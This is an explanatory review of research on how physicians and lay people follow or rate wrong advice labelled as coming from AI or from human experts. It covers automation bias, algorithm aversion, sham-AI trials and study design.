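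The classification was useless because the treatment worked equally well in both categories. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each category recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the treatment had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment as the correct rating.

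| | Patients treated | Rating of effectiveness | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective treatment:** "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| **Effective treatment:** "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless treatment:** "highly sensitive" patients | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| **Useless treatment:** "less sensitive" patients | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Part of the problem is that physicians' decisions shaped the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, which can make the treatment look effective. Five of the roughly seven untreated patients also recovered, but it is hard to learn much from so few. A physician who trusts a wrong classification therefore gathers less of the evidence that could correct it.

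Vinas and colleagues concede that following the classification may have been sensible at the start, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. The final ratings are harder to defend because physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, neither physicians' perception of the AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they treated patients.

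### Does experience protect physicians?

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps, although only five of the radiologists were very experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among residents in breast imaging. Deliberately wrong risk estimates made early-stage residents less accurate, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience with mammograms. In the intensive care simulation, junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that was also not significant.

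Experience may protect physicians from wrong advice by giving them a better answer of their own, rather than by making them more suspicious of AI. In the study by Micocci and colleagues, the few general practitioners who resisted the wrong advice used a dermatoscope more regularly and were more confident in dermatology. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had practised for more than ten years on average, but they had no prior knowledge of the disease, which was fictitious, and they followed the AI's categories.

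Separating the two explanations would require comparing experienced and inexperienced physicians who had given the same right answer before seeing the advice. If experience only improves first answers, both groups should abandon those answers equally often. Dratsch and colleagues could not make this comparison because they did not collect the radiologists' own ratings.

### How much of the harm comes from the AI label

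Bernstein and colleagues explain their results partly by radiologists' tendency to defer to authority and their reluctance to contradict an opinion on the record. These explanations may well be right, but they aren't specific to AI. A senior colleague also has authority, and might have led radiologists to miss just as many cancers by calling the same X-rays normal. Radiologists could also be reluctant to contradict a colleague's report.

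An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues suggests the AI label may not be essential. They ran the same kind of experiment with members of the public but did not present the classification as AI-generated. Those participants also treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the treatment worked better for them. The comparison is loose because both the label and the participants differed between the studies, so an AI label could still have strengthened or weakened the effect among physicians.

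The X-ray experiment could have supplied the missing comparison by adding a session in which the radiologists read the same 90 X-rays with the same results, this time supposedly from a colleague. The order of the sessions could have varied between radiologists. But with five radiologists and four wrongly cleared cancers, only a very large label effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

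## The same advice under two labels: evidence from people who are not physicians

In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label had no detectable effect on which diagnoses they accepted. Experiments with other groups can show whether people outside medicine also rate AI-labelled advice lower but follow it just as often. Some collected far more decisions than the 2021 experiment, so they could detect smaller label effects.

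### Fractures judged by lay people

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using the task closest to the physicians'. In each, 46 lay people saw X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet with short advice such as "AI: Fractured", and said whether they agreed. Everyone judged 196 images twice, once with advice labelled as AI and once with advice labelled as human. Between 33% and 40% of the advice was wrong.

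| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed human advisors | Other participants | Trained radiologists |
| Agreed with right advice | 82% | 84% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 26% | 22% |
| Extra time taken under the AI label | 90 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds |
| Effect of the AI label on agreement | None detected | Slightly less agreement on some images |

In the second experiment, the label affected agreement on X-rays without a fracture. When the advice correctly said "not fractured", people agreed with it 92% of the time if it was labelled as coming from radiologists and 88% if it was labelled as coming from AI. On X-rays with a fracture, the label made no significant difference.

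Each experiment collected about 18,000 decisions, while the 2021 study collected about 2,100 from all its physicians. The first experiment found no label effect, and its larger sample makes this better evidence that the effect is small, at least for lay people comparing AI advice with advice from their peers.

The rates of agreement with wrong advice are harder to compare. Radiologists in the 2021 study accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses, twice the share these lay people accepted. But van Maanen and colleagues had picked the 98 fractures that were easiest to see, and their wrong advice included no false findings to support it.

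### What the delay means

Van Maanen and colleagues used a model of decision-making to work out why people took longer under the AI label. The model has two tallies of evidence, one for agreeing with the advice and one for disagreeing. Both rise as a person looks at the X-ray, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer.

An AI label could slow people down in several ways. If they gave the advice less credence, their tally of evidence for agreeing might rise more slowly or start further from its threshold. Either change would also make them agree less often. If the thresholds for agreeing and disagreeing were both higher, people would need more evidence for either answer, so they would take longer without necessarily agreeing less.

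In the first experiment, the best-fitting version of the model had higher thresholds under the AI label and the same rates of rise under both labels. For agreeing with right advice, the distance to the threshold was 3.51 units under the human label and 3.90 under the AI label, and the tally rose by about 4.01 units per second. The extra distance would take (3.90 − 3.51) / 4.01 seconds, or about 97 milliseconds, close to the observed delay of 90 milliseconds.

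In the first experiment, the label did not lead people to give the advice less weight. They gave much the same answers but took slightly longer. Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the higher thresholds as caution, which they nevertheless call algorithm aversion.

The second experiment supports the explanation only weakly. The estimated probability that the threshold was higher under the AI label (50% would mean no difference) ranged from 70% to 83% in three of the four comparisons and was 31% in the other. In both experiments, people leaned towards agreeing with advice whatever its source. Van Maanen and colleagues estimate that this tendency was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label.

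### A security analyst and an algorithm

Like radiologists, cybersecurity analysts have to decide whether to accept an expert assessment. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues studied this kind of decision in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), but their participants were 57 master's students in computer science. About half had some experience in security, and all received three hours of training the day before the experiment.

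Each student read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about software flaws. Each report came with a recommendation that rated the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw as medium or high. The recommendation supposedly came from either A. Milliband, an analyst with over 15 years of experience, or HackHunter, an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers made some recommendations wrong by changing the centre's rating from medium to high or the reverse.

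The students' odds of disagreeing were 1.9 times as high under the AI label (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8), which would raise a disagreement rate of 30%, for example, to 45%. Yet they thought the recommendations equally biased under both labels, and an equivalence test supported this. The label changed decisions but not ratings, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. However, the students rated only how biased the advice seemed, and they could have considered HackHunter unbiased but still doubted its competence.

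The content of the advice may also explain part of the label effect. In the published plan for the first set of measurements, every recommendation from the human was "medium" and every one from the AI was "high". The statistical model did not account for this difference, so some of the disagreement with the AI may have come from reluctance to rate a threat as high.

The students did not clearly reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones (p = 0.071). Those with security experience disagreed with the recommendations less often overall, but were no better at telling right from wrong ones. The label may have mattered more here than in the fracture experiments because the students had less basis for judging the advice. Most people can see an obvious fracture, but even a trained student may struggle to predict whether hackers will exploit a flaw.

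### Members of the public rate medical advice

AI labels have a clearer effect when members of the public rate medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,050 and 1,230 participants. Participants read four exchanges in which someone asked a medical question online, for example about acid reflux or giving up smoking, and received an answer. The researchers attributed the answers to a physician, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a physician had revised. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it.

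In the first experiment, people rated the answers just under 0.3 standard deviations lower for reliability and empathy when the label said they came from AI than when it said they came from a physician. With a difference of that size, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. Adding a physician to the AI label did not raise the ratings, and the label did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand.

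In the second experiment, participants also said they were less willing to follow the advice under the AI label, by about 0.3 standard deviations. At the end, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label made almost no difference to how many did so, with 19.3% saving the link to the physician's service and 18.5% the link to the chatbot. If the label had reduced link-saving as much as stated willingness, only about 12% would have saved the chatbot's link. But saving a link suggests curiosity about a service, and people may be curious about a chatbot whose advice they would not follow.

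Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Each read advice supposedly from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not seem to make its advice more credible.

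How plausible the advice sounded mattered about as much as the label. In two scenarios, some people read advice that most would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was surprising but also accurate, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower on average, and 0.48 points lower in the chest discomfort scenario. The difference was similar for all three sources. People who judge advice by how plausible it sounds will reject some good advice, and would presumably accept wrong advice that matches their expectations, whoever they think wrote it.

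These ratings are a poor guide to how physicians would use AI advice. A patient may reasonably want an advisor to show empathy, but empathy is irrelevant to whether a shadow on an X-ray is a nodule. A physician can also check a proposed diagnosis against the image, while the participants had only the text and their general knowledge. They also judged advice to a fictional person, so they had no decision of their own to make.

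### Stated opinions and actual use

An experiment on sports forecasts measured both people's opinions of advice and their use of it. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people, many of them involved in the sports concerned, to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. For some matches, participants also saw an estimate supposedly from an expert or an AI. The researchers had produced these estimates themselves by calculating a realistic probability from betting odds and shifting it up or down, so that the high and low versions were about 15 percentage points apart.

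Participants' own forecasts were 4.75 points higher on average when they saw the high version than when they saw the low one. The difference was about 5.4 points under the AI label and 4.1 under the expert label, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.156). Yet when the researchers asked which source had helped most, 29.0% named the expert and 17.3% named the AI.

About half said that neither source had helped, but even their forecasts differed by 2.7 points between the high and low versions. People can evidently follow advice without noticing or admitting it. This experiment comes closest to the 2021 pattern, because people had a more favourable opinion of the human advisor but showed no clear difference in how much they relied on each source. Similarly, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that when people forecast geopolitical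 events, their stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

People's response to a label may depend more on whether they think humans or AI would do the particular task better than on a general preference for one or the other. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers the average judgement of about 50 people, labelled as either human or AI. When the task was to date a painting, recognise a city from a photograph or guess someone's income bracket, most participants thought AI would do better than the average person, and they revised their answers more often under the AI label. For detecting sarcasm, 80% thought a person would do better, and they revised more often under the human label.

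The label affected whether people revised an answer, but not how much they changed it when they did. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that much of the AI label's effect among Danish physicians came from a minority who hardly used the AI. An average label effect can therefore hide the difference between a group who ignore AI advice and a larger group who treat it much like any other advice.

### Aversion or appreciation

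The early evidence that people distrust algorithms was anecdotal. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts' scepticism towards evidence that simple formulas could outperform them, but researchers didn't test this distrust in experiments until decades later. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people preferred advice from algorithms, although many writers had taken 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of distrust. When people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards advice from "an algorithm" but only 30% towards the same advice from other people. The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so both labels were true. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

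*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, tries to reconcile these findings. It concludes that people favour AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise they favour humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. According to its supplement, even when both conditions for favouring AI hold, 80% of new results would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find mild aversion to AI. The newest articles in the analysis date from 2022, and opinions may have changed since.

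Another meta-analysis suggests that consumers' aversion to AI has shrunk over time, especially in judgements of competence. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of research and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Aversion is smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. A rating gap measured in 2021 may therefore be out of date, even among radiologists.

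The meta-analyses do not support the pattern seen in the 2021 radiologists as a general rule, because they found the reverse. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people favoured AI relatively more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis with a similar result. People who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources, but those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice.

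The kind of decision may explain the difference. Many studies of aversion ask people to choose between a human and an AI, so anyone who prefers the human can act on that preference. The radiologists had no such choice, because each saw advice from only one source.

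## Whether participants believe the label, and whether human-made errors resemble AI errors

The 2021 results apply to hospitals only if physicians believed that the advice labelled CHEST-AI came from an AI, the errors in that advice resembled those of real AI systems, and physicians behaved in the short survey roughly as they would in clinical work.

### Did physicians believe in CHEST-AI?

A physician who doesn't notice the AI label, or who suspects that a person wrote the advice, will probably treat it much like a colleague's. If many physicians in the 2021 experiment did so, the label could have had no effect on their decisions even though a real AI system would have had one.

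There are two ways to test whether participants noticed and believed the label. A manipulation check asks them who or what gave the advice, which shows whether they noticed the label. A suspicion probe asks what they thought the study was about or how the system worked, which can bring out doubts without suggesting them. The main text of the article by Gaube and colleagues reports neither.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) provides a benchmark for how often participants doubt an AI label. Participants planned a trip by text chat with a supposed AI, but five freelancers with customer-support experience wrote the replies. Participants then explained how they thought the system worked, and two coders independently identified the same 13 as suspecting a human. The paper reports a suspicion rate of 10.4%, which is 13 out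 of the planned sample of 125. But 140 people remained after the researchers excluded those 13, so the rate was 13 out of 153, or about 8.5%.

Most of the 13 became suspicious because of a typo or a slow reply. Written advice on a survey page involves no waiting, so participants have fewer clues that it came from a human. But radiologists may know what imaging software usually produces, and one of the six in the study by Bernstein and colleagues doubted the cover story.

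Suspicion at this rate could not hide a large label effect if doubters simply treat the advice as human. Suppose that believing the label raises physicians' acceptance of wrong diagnoses by 10 percentage points. If a tenth of the AI group disbelieves it, the measured effect would be 9 points (0.9 × 10). The effect would shrink to 2 points only if 80% of the group disbelieved the label. Doubters who instead suspect a trick and check every diagnosis more carefully would reject more wrong advice, which would look like algorithm aversion.

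Radiologists' ratings did differ by label, which is the best evidence that at least some of them noticed it. In the follow-up, radiologists were also more confident when the advice was labelled as AI. But only rating questions named the advisor, so radiologists may have thought about CHEST-AI when rating it and hardly at all when looking for a nodule. The evidence is also limited to radiologists, because the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label.

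Khadpe and colleagues left the 13 doubters out of their analysis. In a label experiment, this could bias the comparison, because the AI group would lose its most sceptical members while the group with a human advisor, which has less reason to be suspicious, would keep its own. It is safer to analyse everyone and then check whether the result changes without the doubters.

### Equal accuracy on paper

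Gaube and colleagues described both advisors as equal to experts. In a hospital, physicians will often expect an AI system to be either more accurate or less accurate than a colleague, and that expectation may be their main reason for following one more than the other. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system when researchers described it as more accurate.

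Giving both advisors the same record therefore removes part of the effect that the label would have in a hospital. Physicians with a low opinion of their hospital's AI system would follow it less than they followed CHEST-AI, and those who have read that it outperforms radiologists might follow it more.

Describing an agent as highly competent can also make people less willing to use it. Khadpe and colleagues described their agent to some people as a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager" and to others as a trained professional or a shrewd executive. The freelancers didn't know which description each person had read. People were more willing to keep using the agent if they had expected little of it (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42). Both advisors in 2021 were described as highly competent and then made mistakes, so this would distort the label effect only if physicians judge an AI more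 harshly than a person for falling short of its description.

### Errors that no colleague would make

The wrong diagnoses in the 2021 study were plausible to radiologists because radiologists had helped write and check them. Errors from real AI systems don't go through this check. They are also hard to imitate, and the researchers whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed listed simulating faulty performance among the challenges of the Wizard of Oz method.

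AI programs make some errors that a human colleague would be unlikely to make. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* compared an AI program with seven radiologists at finding fractures in children with a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them, including 26 in which all seven were right. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and reported a false one in 24. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because an error that most of the radiologists shared with the AI would not appear among the disagreements. The program may also make more errors on brittle bones than on ordinary ones.

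Radiologists can dismiss nearly all of an AI's false alarms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compares several AI services with radiologists on the same CT scans of the head. The AI services raised 293 false alarms about bleeding in the brain. The radiologists, who could see the AI results, raised four, so they must have dismissed at least 289 of the AI false alarms. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

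Readers correct errors less often when the errors look more like disease. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits (29 of 46) and 46% of those about tiny ones (81 of 177). For benign masses, which are easier to mistake for a tumour, they corrected only 21% (9 of 42). The wrong diagnoses in the 2021 experiment came with supporting findings, so they were probably more like the false alarms about masses.

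### Errors that people and AI share

AI systems and people also fail on some of the same images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five types to classify skin lesions. They then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 images that the networks had got wrong and 80 that every network had got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.08 for the images the networks got wrong and 0.61 for those they got right. Poor image quality explains part of the difference. The selection also makes the overlap look large, since an image that every network gets wrong is likely to be hard for anyone, whereas a single system will make more errors that are particular to it.

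In mammography, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that an AI system missed and at least one radiologist found with 11 that the AI found and at least one radiologist missed. The two groups contained similar types of lesion. The cancers the AI missed were smaller (median 9 mm, compared with 21 mm) and looked less suspicious to radiologists who reviewed them later. The sample is tiny, but these look like misses a human colleague could have made.

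When a physician would have misdiagnosed the case alone, wrong advice does little extra damage, but nobody is left to catch the error. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest that before hospitals adopt a language model, they have the model and unaided physicians diagnose the same cases and count how often both are wrong. In their invented example, physicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The same records would give experimenters genuine AI errors that physicians would not have made themselves.

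### Fluent mistakes

Language models can also support a wrong diagnosis with findings that don't exist. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that leading models of the time often failed to detect abnormalities. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, frequently invented findings or put them in the wrong place. Newer models may do this less, but the remaining errors may not be easier to spot. Amoei and colleagues point out that a confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

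The 2021 advice consisted of false findings in prose, followed by the diagnosis they supported, so it was closer to a language model's report than to a box drawn on a mammogram. Radiologists would probably accept fewer errors from software that marks suspicious areas than the experiment suggests, because they can dismiss many false marks at a glance. There is less reason to think the experiment overstates the problem for a language model that drafts a report.

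Strange errors might also protect physicians indirectly, by making them distrust the system in general. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this among 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents among those who had seen it fail on the easiest diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on the hardest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Physicians may react differently to an AI that mistakes a rib for a tumour, because they know what a competent reader should see.

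### One error in four, and no patient

If errors are rarer in practice than they were in 2021, physicians have less reason to check each diagnosis and may accept a larger share of the wrong ones, though they will see fewer of them. But people may not respond strongly to the error rate. In the diagram experiment, average bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents when failures rose from one in ten to five in ten. Someone who expected the same success rate in their own tasks and bid exactly their expected winnings would have dropped from 45 to 25 cents.

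People can learn how often an advisor is wrong only if they find out the right answers. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, then tested how persuasive it was on a final question. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about the model. The physicians in the 2021 experiment had only the X-rays to check the advice against. In a hospital, a biopsy or a later scan may show whether advice was right, but often weeks later and to a different physician.

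If physicians took less care because no patient was at risk, the survey's figures for wrong advice are too high. But hospital work has its own pressures, such as a queue of unread images and, as Bernstein and colleagues describe, a reluctance to contradict a recorded AI result.

Physicians also could not question either advisor. This made Dr. Johnson less realistic than CHEST-AI, because a real colleague might withdraw a doubtful claim of a nodule when asked to point to it. The experiment may therefore overstate how often physicians accept a colleague's errors and hide a difference between the two sources. But an AI that can hold a conversation may defend its mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations with a language model persuaded people substantially more than a one-line answer did.

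### Months of use

The physicians in the 2021 study had never used CHEST-AI before and used it for only eight cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why behaviour on first use may not predict later behaviour. They separate four effects. The invented figures below, for accuracy after six months, illustrate them.

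| Physicians' history with the tool | Tool available now? | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | No | 70% |
| Never used it | Yes | 76% |
| Used it for six months | Yes | 72% |
| Used it for six months | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the benefit of using the tool for the first time, here 6 points (76 − 70). The habituation effect is the further change after continued use, here −4 points (72 − 76). Their sum, the global effect, is 2 points (72 − 70), which is what a hospital gets in the long run. The skilling effect is the change in how well physicians work without the tool after having used it. Here it is −4 points (66 − 70), so they have become worse at working alone. A one-off survey can at best measure the immediate effect.

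Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They describe three ways reliance could change: physicians may check the advice less and less (growing automation bias), tire of false alarms and ignore the tool, or learn when it is right.

Reports from hospitals contain signs of all three. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, the share of radiologists in one department who felt more secure with the program rose from 46% to 78% in six months. But judging by the percentages, as few as nine people may have answered the second survey, and feeling secure could mean either automation bias or justified confidence. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 users thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.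 About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and two trusted it when it disagreed. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where a chest X-ray tool tends to go wrong and rechecking those findings.

These are statements about trust and habits, which may not match behaviour. They also conflict, as do the findings in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies that found over-reliance in some and a collapse of trust after errors in others. Opinions formed when a tool is introduced can also change. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, early worries about liability and jobs largely faded, while accuracy was a bigger problem than staff had expected.

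Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure the four effects. Some physicians have the tool throughout and some never have it. Others start using it at different dates, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different dates. A common alternative is to switch the tool on or off at random for each case, but then the cases without the tool come from physicians who have already used it, so they don't show what physicians would do if they had never had it. The stepped double wedge design needs many physicians, because a trial with five periods has ten schedules and each needs enough people for a reliable average.

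### Consent and debriefing

Physicians in the 2021 experiment gave informed consent, took part anonymously and could stop at any time. The review board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted the study from full ethical review. However, the physicians could not consent to a deception they had not been told about, and the main text does not mention a debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards.

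The usual defence of the deception is that it puts no patient at risk and that physicians who knew the truth would behave differently. A debriefing still matters, because physicians may otherwise leave with a false idea of what AI can do or keep believing a wrong diagnosis. Holding it after the last answer doesn't affect the results. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, played recorded answers to moral dilemmas in a robotic voice and afterwards told participants that the AI was simulated. Khadpe and colleagues also revealed that a human had been typing.

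Jones and colleagues went further by stating in the consent form that the study required some deception and that a full explanation would follow. This better respects participants' choice, but it may make them suspicious of everything in the study, including the label. A suspicion probe would show whether the warning had that effect.

### Sham AI as a placebo

Clinical trials can use a similar method openly. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a trial with 6,450 patients at 25 Chinese hospitals. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, which can burst. Radiologists use a real AI system for half the patients and a sham system for the other half. In earlier tests, the real system detected 93% of patients with aneurysms and the sham detected 2%. The researchers trained the sham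 system to miss nearly all aneurysms while raising about as many false alarms as the real one.

The sham serves as a placebo. Radiologists may read more carefully because they are in an AI trial, or less carefully because they expect help, but this should affect both groups equally. Any difference between the groups should come from the real system's ability to find aneurysms. The trial holds the label constant and changes the content, the reverse of a label experiment.

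Shi and colleagues plan to use Bang's blinding index to check whether radiologists can tell the systems apart. The index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so pure guessing would give 0 and all correct guesses would give 1. Blinding may be hard to maintain in this trial, since a suggestion that reveals a genuine aneurysm almost certainly comes from the real system. The index would also suit label experiments.

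Patients in the sham group receive an AI that can't help them, and the hospitals must switch off any other aneurysm software while they enrol patients. Several safeguards make this easier to defend. Patients give written consent, and those who decline get an ordinary reading. A junior radiologist reads each scan before seeing any suggestions, and a senior one reviews the report. In an earlier study with 28 radiologists, readings with the sham were not worse than unaided readings by more than a 5% margin. A hospital must also halt the trial if its detection rates fall by more than 5%. The 2021 experiment didn't need these safeguards because its wrong advice was never used in patient care.

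### How to test the assumptions

| Assumption behind the 2021 results | Likely bias if it is false | Design that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians noticed and believed the label | The label effect looks too small | Ask all participants about the source and the study's purpose after the last case |
| Physicians expect AI and colleagues to be equally accurate | The label effect omits the part due to expectations, in either direction | Vary the stated accuracy separately from the label |
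| Human-written errors resemble AI errors | Over-reliance looks too high for software with obvious false alarms, but perhaps not for language models | Collect real errors by AI and by radiologists on the same X-rays, and show each under both labels |
| An error rate of one in four gives the same result as a lower one | The share of errors that physicians accept looks too low | Vary the error rate between groups over a longer series of cases |
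| Physicians are as careful in a survey as with patients | Over-reliance probably looks too high, though time pressure could reverse this | Use the same cases in a realistic simulation with normal workload and records |
| Dialogue would not change the result | Reliance on colleagues may look too high, and reliance on conversational AI too low | Let physicians question the advisor, with the same scripted answers under both labels |
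| Physicians respond to a familiar tool as they do to a new one | Unknown, because reliance may grow, fall or become better calibrated | Run a stepped double wedge trial and analyse wrong advice separately |

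## Physicians given wrong advice by real AI systems

Physicians also follow wrong advice from real AI systems. The harm ranges from none detected, in an experiment on treating sepsis, to a 32-percentage-point drop in detection of certain breast cancers.

In some of these studies, researchers planted errors in a real system's output, and in others they studied the system's own mistakes. Planted errors are easier to control, while a system's own errors are authentic but usually fewer.

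### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in judging their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

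Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored each answer for its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

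These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with errors. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the same share consulted it on the cases with errors, the wrong advice would have lowered the scores of those who read it by about 40 points (28 / 0.7).

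Part of that loss is the help physicians would have got from right advice, because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no unaided group. Physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group.

Gaube and colleagues proposed in 2021 that physicians should see AI advice only when they ask for it. The physicians in this trial could choose whether to look at the advice, and its errors still lowered their scores. However, no group was required to read the advice, so the trial can't show whether having the choice helped.

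### Answers that come with citations

Chanda and colleagues studied a language model's own errors. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering a question, then displays the passages it used. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. After seeing CORA's answer to a question, they judged whether each passage supported it and then decided whether to change their own answer. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

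Overall, physicians corrected wrong answers and kept right ones at rates just over 64%. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Own wrong answers corrected when CORA was right | Own right answers kept when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
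| None supports CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians would have been right more often if they had followed CORA every time, so they did not simply trust it too much. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, while physicians were right in 82.6% after seeing its answers. In 75 decisions, physicians saw no support in the citations and either CORA's answer or their own first answer was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of these, and physicians corrected themselves in only 17 of the 50.

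Physicians' trust in CORA was poorly calibrated. They relied on it too little when its citations looked weak and gave up too many right answers when the citations looked strong. Once they saw citations that seemed to support the advice, they could barely tell right advice from wrong. They changed 77% of their wrong answers when CORA was right and 65% of their right answers when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A general warning to trust CORA less might have saved some of the 15 right answers that physicians gave up in this situation, but it would also have risked losing some of the 93 corrections they made.

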